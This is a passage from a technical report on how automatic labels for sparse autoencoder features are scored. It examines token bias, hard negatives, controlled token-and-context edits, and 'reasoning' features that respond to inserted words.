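| Token concentration | Features | Best | Human experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow (at least 0.5) | 5 | 91.6% | 70.0% | 91.6% | 89.5% |
| Moderate (0.2 to 0.5) | 12 | 89.3% | 70.2% | 83.1% | 87.2% |
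| Broad (0.1 to 0.2) | 5 | 79.0% | 67.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% |
| Diffuse (below 0.1) | 5 | 76.7% | 59.5% | 74.2% | 76.2% |

Features that fire mainly on one token get the highest scores. This may be because naming the token is enough to score well, or because such features are simpler to describe. Token concentration, like entropy, can't distinguish token detectors from context-dependent features, so some of the labels behind the 91.6% could be missing a condition on context. Most groups have five features, so the differences are only suggestive.

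### Why the human labels scored badly

Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the human labels better than the automatic ones by their own criteria, and believe that the scorer penalises edge cases and precise limits. Their clearest example is a feature that Delphi labelled "The phrase 'so far'". According to the human label, the feature fires on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". Delphi's label scored 97.5% on detection, compared with 59% for the human label.

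The scorer must have misapplied the human label because of its wording, since the label's content can't explain this gap. Every passage that fits Delphi's label also fits the human one, so a scorer that applied both correctly would accept at least as many activating passages with the human label. The human label could do worse only on non-activating passages that contain "thus far" or "to date", which are too rare in random text to lower the score by 38 points. This is good evidence of scorer bias against complicated labels, but Delphi's label isn't an example of surface token bias, because it is too narrow if the human label is right, whereas "the word 'stop'" is too broad.

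The human labels may also be harder to use than they need to be. The label "the phrases 'so far', 'thus far' and 'to date'" would cover the same phrases as the example in fewer words and would probably score much better. Parkhamchuk and Payne didn't report scores for simplified versions, so it's unclear how much of the 16-point average gap between Delphi and the experts comes from wording.

Some human labels describe things that detection isn't designed to test. The experts' label for the feature that anticipates words related to applications scored 55%, compared with 85.5% for Delphi's description of the input. To apply the experts' label, the scorer would have to guess what Gemma would predict next at each point in a passage.

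Another human label, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored only 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing, although it did well in manual testing. An uninformative label should get about 50% in a balanced test. But if a test has more activating than non-activating passages, a scorer that rejects every passage will get less than 50% in plain accuracy. With EleutherAI's mix of 50 activating and 20 non-activating passages, it would get 29%. Something similar may have happened here, because a cautious scorer could easily reject passages as not "nonstandard".

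Parkhamchuk and Payne also suggest that many features have no clean one-sentence label, so no method can score much higher. They treat the low human scores as weak evidence for such a ceiling. But a ceiling would explain why Delphi and the agent have similar scores, not why the experts score so far below both. If messy features were the reason, the experts should trail Delphi by more on diffuse features than on narrow ones. Instead, their average is 19.5 points below Delphi's on narrow features and 16.7 points below on diffuse ones.

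Word frequency is a simpler explanation for the other evidence of a ceiling. The label "month names in temporal contexts" scored 95% on detection and 99% on fuzzing for one feature, while "function words in narrative text" scored 39% and 68% for another. Month names are rare in random passages and function words are in almost all of them, so the detection scores would differ widely even if both labels were equally accurate about where their features fire. Parkhamchuk and Payne instead infer that some features have clean patterns and others don't.

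Scorer bias and awkward wording therefore probably explain much of the human labels' deficit, and they are the only plausible explanations for features like the "so far" one. Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the automatic labels and did the scoring, so labels in its own style may also have been easier for it to apply. Repeating the scoring with a different model could test this. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses two models from different companies, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small, and has each test the other's labels.

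### Passages chosen to be difficult

The most direct remedy is to replace the random passages with hard negatives, which are non-activating passages that resemble the activating ones. If every hard negative contains "stop", a scorer given the label "the word 'stop'" marks every passage in the test as activating. The label's balanced accuracy falls from 99.8% to 50%, the same as guessing, while a label that correctly specifies the context can still reach 100%.

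A token label that scores 50% on this test can still be useful. In the example, the feature fires on one token in 100,000 overall, but on one "stop" token in ten. The label helps find places where the feature might fire, but hard negatives show that it can't predict which of those places will activate the feature.

Hard negatives expose different mistakes depending on what they share with the activating passages. Those with the same token in a different context expose token labels on context-dependent features, while those with the same topic but without the token expose topic labels on token features. If a feature detects the word "coffin" and its label is "funerals", a funeral report that never mentions a coffin should lower the score, and a figurative use of "coffin" would show that the label also misses activations. A test with only one kind of hard negative would favour either token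 labels or abstract ones.

George Ma, Samuel Pfrommer and Somayeh Sojoudi developed a version of this approach in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*. They select non-activating sentences that are similar to the activating ones, and report that this exposes biases in existing methods. They also say that labels are often too broad. We would expect this if explainers leave out conditions, but the problem isn't specific to token labels, because abstract labels can be too broad as well. Similar sentences would expose a bad token label only if enough of them contained the token, and sentences can be close in meaning without sharing it.

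Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi also changed how explainers write labels. Each label has separate components, so it can cover a feature with several meanings, and the explainer refines it step by step in a branching search. They report that both changes improve label quality. A label with components might describe the "buffer" and "Buffy" feature better than a single sentence would.

Hard negatives can also come from passages that activate neighbouring features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tests each label on random passages and on up to 50 passages where the feature is inactive but a feature with a similar output direction fires. EleutherAI tried neighbouring features in 2024, but put the results in an appendix because its method didn't properly account for features that fire together.

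*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines cases where many features have the same label and proposes a score based on pairs of passages. For each feature, a program finds its neighbours, the features that most often fire in the same places. A judge then rates how well the label fits one passage for the feature and one for a neighbour. The score is the share of pairs in which the feature's own passage gets the higher rating. If two features fire on "stop" but in different contexts, the label "the word 'stop'" will fit both passages equally well, so it will fail.

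The choice of neighbours could prevent that comparison, though. The program measures overlap by dividing the number of texts where both features fire by the number where at least one does. A feature for "stop" after "don't" and one for "stop" after "bus" would seldom fire in the same text, so their overlap would be close to zero and the program might never pair them. Choosing neighbours with similar output directions could work better, if the SAE represents the two uses in similar ways.

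*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* also suggests a correction that takes less work, which is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. If five features are all labelled "the word 'stop'", a score of 0.998 would fall to 0.20. This would flag token labels that the explainer overuses, but it would also lower the scores of correct ones. If one of the five features does fire on every "stop", its label would lose four-fifths of its score because the explainer had mislabelled the other four.

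Some features also have no hard negatives. If a feature fires on every "stop", there are no examples where the word appears and the feature stays inactive. If a thorough search finds no such examples in text that uses the word in varied contexts, that is good evidence for the token label.

### Grading features without a label

A score can also leave out the label and measure whether a reader can recognise the feature's pattern. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, show a person or language model five passages, four that activate a feature and one "intruder" that doesn't. Brackets mark the firing tokens in the four activating passages and random tokens in the intruder. The score is how often the reader finds the intruder, and random guessing would give 20%.

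The two researchers averaged 64% accuracy on 105 features of a small model, SmolLM2 135M, and 78% on passages with the strongest activations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy correlated with theirs at 0.83. The test avoids any bias in how explainers write labels, and a feature can score well on it even if its pattern is hard to put into words.

Readers can also pass the intruder task by matching tokens. For the "stop" feature, four passages would have brackets around "stop" and the intruder would have them around something else. A reader could choose correctly without noticing what comes before the word, and would get the same score on a feature that fires on every "stop". Human accuracy on this task correlated at 0.77 with fuzzing and only 0.48 with detection, which suggests that readers rely heavily on the marked tokens.

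A faster variant from Paulo and Belrose tests whether a small embedding model places activating passages closer to one another than to non-activating ones. The model didn't seem to use the brackets around marked tokens, so they trained it further on passages that contained them. Before this training, its scores correlated more with detection (0.60) than with fuzzing (0.50). Afterwards, the correlations were 0.52 with detection and 0.87 with fuzzing. The training seems to have changed the score from one that mostly reflected context to one that mostly reflects tokens.

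Intruder detection would be more informative about context if the intruder contained the same token, with the same brackets, in a place where the feature doesn't activate. Paulo and Belrose ran a related test with five passages that all activate the feature, one of them at a different strength from the other four. When four passages came from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one 51% of the time. With four weak passages and one strong one, it succeeded only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They conclude that most features can't be simple on-off detectors for a single concept. A feature might, for example, fire weakly on every "stop" but strongly when the word follows "don't".

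## Tests that change the token and the context separately

A search for hard negatives can only find combinations of token and context that somebody has already written. "Angeles" seldom appears without "Los", so the search may never find a passage that shows whether a feature depends on "Angeles" itself or on the "Los" before it. Researchers can write such passages themselves. They start from a passage that activates the feature, change either the token or the context while keeping the other fixed, and measure the activation each time.

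### Four versions of one passage

Suppose a feature fires on "coffin" in a report of a funeral. The complete test uses four sentences in a two-by-two design.

| | Original token | New token |
|---|---|---|
| **Original context** | A: "The mourners gathered around the coffin" | C: "The mourners gathered around the car" |
| **New context** | B: "The magician climbed out of the coffin" | D: "The magician climbed out of the car" |

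The contexts differ only before the last word, because later text can't affect the activation there. If A, B, C and D also stand for the activation on the last word of each sentence, then

token effect = [(A − C) + (B − D)] / 2

context effect = [(A − B) + (C − D)] / 2

interaction = (A − C) − (B − D) = A − B − C + D

The token effect is the average gain from using "coffin" instead of "car", and the context effect is the average gain from using the funeral instead of the magic show. The interaction measures how much more the token matters in the original context than in the new one. Here are three invented features.

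| Feature | A | B | C | D | Token effect | Context effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token detector | 8.0 | 7.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 7.75 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Topic feature | 8.0 | 0.3 | 7.2 | 0 | 0.55 | 7.45 | 0.5 |
| Token in context | 8.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 7.4 |

For the token detector, the token effect is [(8.0 − 0.1) + (7.6 − 0)] / 2 = 7.75. The activation hardly changes when the context changes from a funeral to a magic show, so the results support the label "the word 'coffin'". An explainer that wrote "funerals" would have made the reverse error, naming the context instead of the token.

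The topic feature keeps firing when "car" replaces "coffin" and stops when the text is no longer about a funeral. Its label should be "funerals". Labeling it "the word 'coffin'" would show surface token bias.

The last feature needs both the token and the context. Either one alone produces almost no activation, as the interaction of 7.4 shows, so the roughly equal token and context effects don't mean that each contributes half of the activation. The right label is "'coffin' in text about funerals", and both of the shorter labels would be too broad.

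Real features can fall between these patterns. Suppose a feature fires on "coffin" at 8 in funeral reports and at 3 elsewhere, and doesn't fire on other words. It would have a token effect of 5.5, a context effect of 2.5 and an interaction of 5. Its label should include both the word and the stronger activation in funeral reports.

The sentence with both changes is useful even though its expected activation is zero, because it can help show that the feature responds to something the edits didn't change. If the feature fires at 8 on all four sentences, all three measures are zero, and the feature is responding to something else the sentences share, such as a noun after "the".

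A test can show an interaction between the token and the context even when the model only adds their contributions. In the SAE formula given earlier, suppose "coffin" adds 6 to the total, the funeral context adds 6, and the constant is −6. The feature then fires at 6 when both are present and stays at zero otherwise. The label "'coffin' in text about funerals" is still correct, because it only describes when the feature fires.

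Each grid also tests only one replacement token, so a feature that fires on "coffin", "casket" and "urn" would look like a detector for "coffin" if the replacement were "car". The most informative replacement is one for which the competing labels predict different activations. "Casket" tests whether the feature responds to the word "coffin" or to its meaning, and "coffee" tests whether it responds to the whole word or only to its first few letters.

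### Sentences written to fit a label

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* was an early attempt to test automatic labels on new text. The team counted about 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8 under the 2023 method, and sampled 300 of them. To measure each label's precision, the team had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and put each one in a sentence, then measured how often the neuron fired on them. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for strings on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each string fitted the label.

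For 300 labels in the top 0.6% by the original score, precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. Labels assigned to neurons at random got an F1 score of zero, compared with 0.56 for the real ones, so the real labels do carry information. The original score did not predict the new one among these 300 labels (the correlation was −0.1), but their original scores were all high, which leaves little room for a correlation.

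This test can catch a faulty token label that testing on random passages would miss, because every test sentence contains something the label covers. Labels about the form of words, such as their spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for other labels. Even for labels about form, more than a fifth of the strings that should have activated the neuron did not. One possible reason is that the labels leave out a condition on context.

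One published example looks like a case of this. A neuron labeled "the word 'most' and words related to comparison" fired in a sentence about "most people" but not in one about "the most talented artist in the group". "Most" means a majority in the first sentence and forms a superlative in the second. This compares two senses of the same word, although the team did not design it as a test, and the sentences differ in many other ways. A deliberate test would use several sentences for each sense and keep the rest of the wording as similar as possible.

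The examples for another neuron, labelled "days of the week", cover three of the four combinations of token and context, lacking only a sentence with "Facebook" and no "on". In the order of the table above, activation was high for days after "on", low for days without "on", and high for "Facebook" and "Google" after "on". This is the pattern of a feature that depends on context, here the preceding word, while the label names a set of words that often follow it. The preposition may not be the whole condition, since the examples of success for this label include "every Wednesday evening".

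The team also tested a neuron labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" by writing pairs of sentences that swapped an adjective for its opposite, such as a "negligible" and a "drastic" impact on the economy. The activations were similar for both, so the neuron doesn't distinguish small changes from large ones, and the label is too narrow. Because the context stayed the same, the pairs can't show whether the neuron needs a sentence about change or would fire on "negligible" and "drastic" anywhere. When the researchers inspected 100 labels with recall errors, they found at least six where the neuron fired on opposites.

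Their intervention test checks whether the model uses a neuron in the way its label suggests. In one task, they ran GPT-2 XL on "The year after 2023 is" but set some of its neurons to the values they had taken on "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons encode the year, the model should output 2001. On most tasks, neurons selected using GPT-4's labels changed the answer about as often as randomly chosen ones. Neurons labelled as numerical changed it somewhat more often than random ones. Neurons whose activity tracked the relevant words changed it far more often than either, so the task could detect an effect. They never found a neuron that could change an answer on its own.

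These results are evidence about whether the labels help to control the model. They provide little evidence for or against surface token bias, because replacing a neuron's value doesn't show whether the token or the context produced the original value. A token detector with a correct label could fail the intervention test if many other neurons carry the same information.

### Removing and replacing the context

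Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, edited passages without a language-model explainer. They took the passages that most strongly activated each neuron in a small six-layer model and found the token with the highest activation in each. They restored the text before that token one token at a time, working backwards, until the activation reached half its original value. They then replaced each remaining token with a padding symbol and measured how much activation the neuron lost. They used a second model, DistilBERT, to generate likely substitutes for the context tokens that mattered, and kept those that preserved at least half of the activation.

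The result is a graph showing which tokens make a neuron fire and what context each one needs. One neuron in layer 4 responds in the phrase "category: reptiles", but its activation also depends on an earlier "idae", as in "Gekkonidae", a family of geckos. The distance between "idae" and the phrase varies. An explainer that saw only the end of the passage could easily describe the neuron as responding to the word "reptiles" and miss its dependence on "idae".

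Foote and colleagues compared the graphs with a token lookup table, which is close to the best token label one could write from the same ten passages. They tested both on ten other passages that strongly activated each neuron.

| Layer | Graph: precision | Graph: recall | Token lookup: precision | Token lookup: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
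| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.81 |

Averaged over thousands of neurons, the lookup table finds most of the firings but also predicts many that don't happen, as the label "the word 'stop'" does. Its precision falls by more than half from the first layer to the last. The graph's higher precision shows that at least some of the information the table lacks is in the preceding text. The graph also gets worse with depth, so it misses a good deal of what the later neurons respond to. The table may exaggerate the weakness of token labels, since it includes any token on which the neuron fired strongly even once in the ten passages.

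The method covers only half of the two-by-two design because it changes the context around the token a neuron fires on but never replaces that token. If a neuron responds to a topic, the graph lists the words it happened to fire on in the sample, each with some context. Foote and colleagues suggest matching abstract concepts instead of exact tokens as a future improvement.

### New text that resembles the old

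Another approach is to write new text like the passages that activate a feature and check whether the feature fires again. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, call the success rate the feature's sensitivity. They give GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages with the firing tokens marked, but no label for the feature, and it writes new passages that share their common traits. In early trials, adding an automatic label made the new text less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general and imprecise. This would be expected if labels omit conditions that are visible in the passages, though the paper gives no figures for the effect.

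They applied the test to an SAE with a million features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features in this SAE with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Parkhamchuk and Payne nevertheless cite this work as finding that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity. Average sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, ranging from 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features and from 0.85 to 0.87 with a million.

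GPT-4.1-mini might have written bad examples, so annotators compared the new passages with the originals without knowing where they came from. They rated 79% of the generated passages that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83% for passages that did activate it.

Low sensitivity has at least two explanations. The feature may have a condition that neither GPT-4.1-mini nor the annotators noticed. Or it may have gaps that no sensible label would describe, because a more specific feature fires in its place, which researchers call absorption. Tian and colleagues give the example of a general mathematics feature that doesn't fire on algebra because the SAE has a separate algebra feature.

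High sensitivity doesn't show whether a token label is right. If every example contains "don't stop", GPT-4.1-mini will probably keep both words in the new passages, and the feature will fire whether or not it needs "don't". All the new passages are meant to fall in the same cell of the grid, the one with the original token in a suitable context.

The sample also leaves out many features for which context may matter most. Tian and colleagues cut each passage to ten tokens on either side of the firing token, and kept only features that still fired on at least 90% of their own shortened passages. This filter removed 51% of the features they examined in the smallest Gemma Scope SAEs and 79% in the largest. Some of the excluded features presumably depend on text more than ten tokens back.

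### Agents that choose their own tests

Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent can write four kinds of test. Positive tests should activate the feature if the current label is right, and negative tests should not. Contrastive pairs are matched texts that differ only in the supposed cause. The agent uses break tests to look for unusual cases that would prove the label wrong.

The agent's sentences about music videos, mentioned earlier, were a negative test. They didn't activate the feature, which rules out the token label "video" but doesn't establish the agent's conclusion that the feature responds to recorded evidence. A contrastive pair could test that conclusion by changing "the video showed him entering the bank" to "the recording showed him entering the bank". If the feature fires on both, "recorded evidence" is a reasonable label. If it fires only on the first, it probably detects "video" in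 a context of evidence. The agent's label would then be too broad because it covers other words for recordings, just as "video" was too broad because it covered music videos.

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called DAFI that can put every ordinary token in the vocabulary into the same short template. Gemma 2 2B has 255,994 such tokens. DAFI first tries each token alone after the start marker. If that reveals nothing, it can add context and scan the vocabulary again.

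The agent tested each token both alone and after "Despite". Feature 3450 on layer 18 did not fire on any token alone, but 39 tokens activated it after "Despite", including "soundness", "flawless" and "reassurance".

| | "flawless" | Nearly all other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| **After "Despite"** | 9.06 | 0 |
| **Alone** | 0 | 0 |

The interaction is 9.06, as large as the activation. A label that listed "flawless" and "soundness" would show surface token bias. The label "words after 'Despite'" would be wrong for almost the whole vocabulary. Something like "a good quality mentioned as a concession" fits the examples. Further scans are needed to test whether "Although" would work as well as "Despite".

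Another feature, in layer 6, behaved like a token detector. In an earlier run, it fired on the PHP keyword "endforeach" in all six templates, with activations between 23 and 33. The activating passages on Neuronpedia did not contain this token, so an explainer that relied on them could not have named it.

DAFI also scores labels on new text. A language model writes prompts that should activate the feature and "boundary" prompts that are close in meaning but don't fit the label. The score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on the two sets. For example, a feature that fires on one "stop" in ten might be labeled "the word 'stop'". The boundary prompts might contain "halt" or "pause" and would correctly leave the feature inactive. But if the positive prompts use "stop" in typical ways, only about 10% of them would succeed, and the score would be 2 × 0.1 × 1 / (0.1 + 1), or 0.18. The same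 label gets about 0.998 for detection with random passages.

The score is worse at catching labels that are too narrow. Feature 1830, also on layer 18, has 45 activating passages on Neuronpedia, and the English word "the" dominates them. When DAFI tested tokens alone, the feature fired on "InThe" and on the Italian "nel" and "nella", which mean "in the". Perhaps the feature fires on "the" only after "in", and these tokens already contain that context. DAFI's most specific label, about Italian words such as "nel" and "nella", scored perfectly on both sets of prompts, even though it leaves out "the", the English word on which the feature mostly fires in ordinary text. Because the prompts start from the label, a label can pass while describing only a small part of a feature's behaviour.

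### What an edit has to keep the same

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) give a rule for choosing edits: "The controls must preserve what the claim says should remain invariant." A feature for a grammatical contrast should still respond to that contrast when the words change, but a feature for a word needn't respond once that word is replaced.

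The same edit can therefore be a fair test of one label and an unfair test of another. Replacing "coffin" with "casket" is a fair test of the label "funerals", which implies that the exact word doesn't matter. But if the feature stops firing after this edit, that is no reason to reject the label "the word 'coffin'". That label implies that the context doesn't matter, so a fair test of it changes the context and keeps the word.

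Paraphrases are risky because they can remove what the label describes. The idiom feature from the start of this report fires on "nail" in "hit the nail on the head". Paraphrasing this as "was exactly right" keeps the meaning but removes the idiom, so the label "idioms" is still correct if the feature stops firing. A better replacement would be another idiom with a similar meaning.

An edit can also change more than the experimenter intended. This happens in some of the pairs of opposites written to test the "small or minor changes" label. In one pair, "received no recognition and was mediocre" becomes "received recognition and was noteworthy" in a description of an exhibition, which removes a negation as well as changing the adjective. In DAFI's scans, adding "Despite" also moves the following token one place further from the start of the text, where models can behave unusually. A scan with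 a neutral word such as "The" in the same place would separate the effect of "Despite" from the effect of position. Position alone is an unlikely explanation, though, because only 39 tokens responded.

Position seems to have affected the sensitivity test too. In about 30% of the generated passages, five or fewer tokens came before the token meant to activate the feature, and those passages failed more often. Eight features had a label score above 0.9 but a sensitivity of zero. For three of them, Tian and colleagues think the passages may have failed because they began with the text that was supposed to activate the feature.

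Unnatural text is harder to avoid when an experiment crosses two tokens with two contexts, because all four combinations have to make sense. For the "stop" feature, an experimenter might write "don't stop", "bus stop", "don't go" and "bus go", but "bus go" is so odd that the feature's activation on it may reveal little about ordinary language. Replacing "go" with "pass" makes all four phrases natural. But "stop" is a verb after "don't" and a noun after "bus", so this grid can't show whether the feature needs the negation or just the verb. Testing "please stop", which has the verb without the negation, would help to decide. The padding symbols in *Neuron to Graph* create similarly unnatural text, which may be why its later step uses likely substitutes. These are more natural but tend to resemble the original, so they test only contexts close to the ones already known.

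A word's tokenization can change even when the word looks the same. For example, "coffin" becomes a different token when it is moved to the start of a sentence. A rare replacement word may split into several tokens, and the feature may fire only on the last. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* took the highest activation over all of a word's tokens to avoid missing such cases. Experimenters testing one exact token should compare the token sequences before and after the edit. For languages with more than one script, Lamsiyah and colleagues point to transliteration as a control, since it changes the tokens but keeps the words.

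Absorption can make a correct topic label fail. If "hearse" replaces "coffin" in the funeral report and the feature stops firing, the SAE may have a separate feature for hearses. Testing several replacements would reveal this, because the feature would still fire on most of them.

Edits after the firing token are a useful check on the experiment. They shouldn't change the activation on that token, so any real difference points to a mistake, such as a change in how the tokenizer split the word.

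### How much of the design anyone has used

None of these studies tests all four cells for a large set of automatic labels. *Neuron to Graph* changes the contexts for every neuron in a model but keeps the token that makes the neuron fire. The sensitivity test covers thousands of features but doesn't separate the effect of the token from that of the context. DAFI's scans can cover all four cells, but in a trial with 100 features, the agent requested follow-up scans for only five, all on the same layer. None of the studies includes a planned set of tests that use the same word in different senses, so "most" and "video" remain isolated examples. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) combines inserted tokens with paraphrases, but for features that supposedly track reasoning.

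By the standards of Lamsiyah and colleagues, most automatic labels therefore have weak or moderate support. They call the evidence for a label weak if it consists only of selected activating examples, and moderate if the label also predicts activations on unseen text. Stronger evidence requires hard negatives, counterexamples and a label that distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

Writing the texts for these tests seems to be a bigger obstacle than computing power. For a grid of 20 tokens in 20 contexts, each feature needs contexts in which 20 different words all sound natural and nothing else changes. Each grid has 400 texts. At 32 tokens per text, testing all 16,384 features in a Gemma Scope SAE would take about 210 million tokens, roughly twice the amount of text that Gurnee and colleagues used to compare GPT-2 neurons.

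Researchers could reduce the work by starting with the token lookup table and running the complete grid only on features that the table predicts well, such as the one for "Angeles". For the other features, they only have to find the condition that a token label would miss.

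## Features called "reasoning" that respond to inserted tokens

Editing a passage can also show that a label is too abstract. If a label names an idea, an experimenter can insert the feature's most strongly activating tokens into text that lacks the idea and check whether the feature still fires. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, by George Ma, Zhongyuan Liang, Irene Chen and Somayeh Sojoudi, appears to report the largest experiment of this kind, on what other researchers call reasoning features. People chose that name, so the results concern abstract labels in general, not how explainer models label features.

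### How a feature gets the name

Many recent language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. To find the features behind this, researchers often compare activations on such text with activations on other text, and pick the features that fire more on the first. Ma and colleagues followed the same recipe. They took reasoning text from two collections, one of 1,000 hard mathematics problems with solutions written by Gemini and DeepSeek-R1, and one of about 6,000 general questions with written-out reasoning. The other text came from the Pile, a large mixture of web pages, books and papers. From each source they sampled 1,000 passages of at most 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest activation in each passage. They then calculated Cohen's d,

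d = (average on reasoning text − average on other text) / s

where s is the standard deviation within the two groups. For each configuration (one model, one layer and one reasoning collection), the 100 features with the highest d became the candidates.

Reasoning text differs from web text in much more than reasoning. It contains more first-person planning, mathematical terms and words like "wait", so a detector for "wait" can get a high d. The candidates also separate the two kinds of text less sharply than their name suggests. In one configuration, the average candidate fired more strongly on a reasoning passage than on a web passage in about 67% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The two reasoning collections also yielded mostly different features. On any one layer of the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features were on both lists, which is hard to explain if the candidates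 track reasoning in general.

### Inserting tokens into ordinary text

For each candidate, the team built a token lookup table from the reasoning text and ranked the tokens by their average activation. They used the same ranking for pairs of adjacent tokens that occurred at least three times and for triples that occurred at least twice.

They then inserted high-ranking entries into passages from the Pile. Four of the eight insertion methods used three single tokens, which were placed at the start of the passage, spread through it, substituted for random words, or added as a list with commas. Others inserted two pairs or one triple, and the contextual methods inserted a token along with words that often precede it. Three tokens make up less than 5% of a 64-token passage. These insertions fill the cell of the two-by-two design in which the original token appears in a new context.

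The team recalculated d between 500 passages with insertions and 500 without, and classified each candidate by its largest effect across the insertion methods. An effect of at least 0.8 is large, one from 0.5 up to 0.8 is medium, and one from 0.2 up to 0.5 is weak. The table gives the percentage of candidates in each class for the configurations at the extremes and for all 14 main configurations combined.

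| Model and layer | Reasoning text | Large | Medium | Weak | Below 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 17 | Mathematics | 58 | 13 | 19 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 | Mathematics | 63 | 9 | 18 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | Mathematics | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| All 14 main configurations | Both | 44 | 12 | 18 | 26 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | General questions | 1 | 7 | 35 | 57 |

Inserted tokens raised the activation of between 45% and 90% of the candidate features in the 14 main configurations. The paper's abstract gives this range for all 22 configurations, but including the other eight widens it to between 43% and 96%. The 43% comes from two Gemma 2 configurations, and the 96% from a configuration in which the team selected candidates by how often they fire instead of by d.

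In eight of the 14 main configurations, the inserted tokens had a larger average effect on the candidate features than real reasoning text did. On layer 27 of Gemma 3 4B, for example, the average d was 1.47 for insertions and 0.89 for mathematical reasoning. The comparison favours the insertions, since they used each feature's strongest tokens and its most effective method. It is still good evidence that many of these features respond to particular words even in text without reasoning.

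### How much the percentages establish

The range of 45% to 90% includes weak effects, which are very small. If activations followed a bell curve, a d of 0.2 would mean that a passage with insertions has a higher activation than one without in about 56% of pairs. With only medium and large effects included, the range for the main configurations falls to between 29% and 75%. For Gemma 2 2B on general questions, the figure drops from 43% to 8%.

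With 500 passages in each group, fewer than 1% of features with no real response should reach 0.2 by chance, even when the best of eight results is taken for each feature. But taking the best result makes the finding less specific, because a feature that needs a particular three-token phrase counts the same as one that needs a single word. The contextual methods make it less specific still, since they insert some of the original context along with the token. They probably mattered little on layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, where putting three separate tokens at the start had the strongest effect for about 70% of the candidates.

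More seriously, the experiment had no comparison with random tokens. Three unrelated tokens at the start disrupt a passage, and the team took the highest activation anywhere in the passage, so part of a rise could be a reaction to the disruption. Repeating the experiment with three random tokens would measure that part.

The insertions also show only that tokens can raise a feature's activation, not that context is irrelevant to it. On layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, the average activation across candidates was 417 on web text, 550 after insertion and 558 on reasoning text, but a few features with very high activations dominate these averages. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so the inserted tokens seem to take a typical candidate only about a third of the way from web text to reasoning text. A label that names only the tokens would be incomplete for such a feature. The paper calls every candidate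 with a large effect "token-driven", a looser use of the term than in the earlier sections.

Ma and colleagues also measured token concentration, the share of a feature's total activation that falls on its 30 most strongly activating tokens. Across the layers of Gemma 3 4B, concentration was lower in the middle than in the early or late layers. They therefore tested middle and later layers, where they thought reasoning features were most likely to exist. Between 30% and 78% of the candidate features had more than half of their activation on their top 30 tokens.

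More concentrated features did not seem to respond more to inserted tokens, although one would expect them to. The team tested seven layers in three models with both collections. On all seven, the candidates chosen with general questions had higher average concentration than those chosen with mathematics, but on six, inserted tokens affected them less. Like token entropy, the concentration figures can't show whether a feature also fires on the same tokens in other text.

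### Counterexamples and paraphrases

Inserted tokens had little or no effect on 364 of the 1,400 candidates in the main configurations. The team tested 248 of these by searching for counterexamples, a method Ma and Sojoudi had already used to falsify ordinary feature labels. Gemini 3 Pro received a feature's top tokens and some strongly activating passages, and proposed what the feature detects. It then wrote two kinds of test. The first was text that fits the proposed pattern but contains no reasoning. This counted as a counterexample if the feature's activation exceeded half of its maximum on reasoning text. The second was a paraphrase of an activating passage that keeps the reasoning but changes the wording. This counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search stopped after three counterexamples of each kind or ten rounds.

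Gemini classified none of the 248 features as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence for 236 of them. The result was the same for 117 more features from Llama 3.1 8B and two Gemma 2 models.

The full results for 20 features on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B include examples of these tests. Feature 4010 fires on "I" in "First, I need to", and it fires as strongly in "First, I need to wipe the table" as in a plan for dividing cookies among friends. It doesn't fire on a paraphrase that starts with Olivia's seven marbles, adds two and gets nine. Feature 444 fires on nouns such as "process" and "sentence", including in a description of an editor who circles a sentence in red. It barely fires on "I have to subtract 27 from 100", although the passage goes on to explain why borrowing is necessary.

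The tests of feature 444 are convincing because subtraction is clearly reasoning and editing a page isn't. Other tests are weaker, since wiping a table because dinner left crumbs is a simple plan, and one of the supposed non-reasoning texts for another feature works out which car tyre looks low. These examples count against the label "mathematical reasoning" but are compatible with "first-person planning". Some paraphrases also lose the reasoning they should keep. One passage in which the model plans an answer about artificial intelligence becomes a plain statement that background information helps AI systems interpret ambiguous queries, and a planning feature should not activate on that statement.

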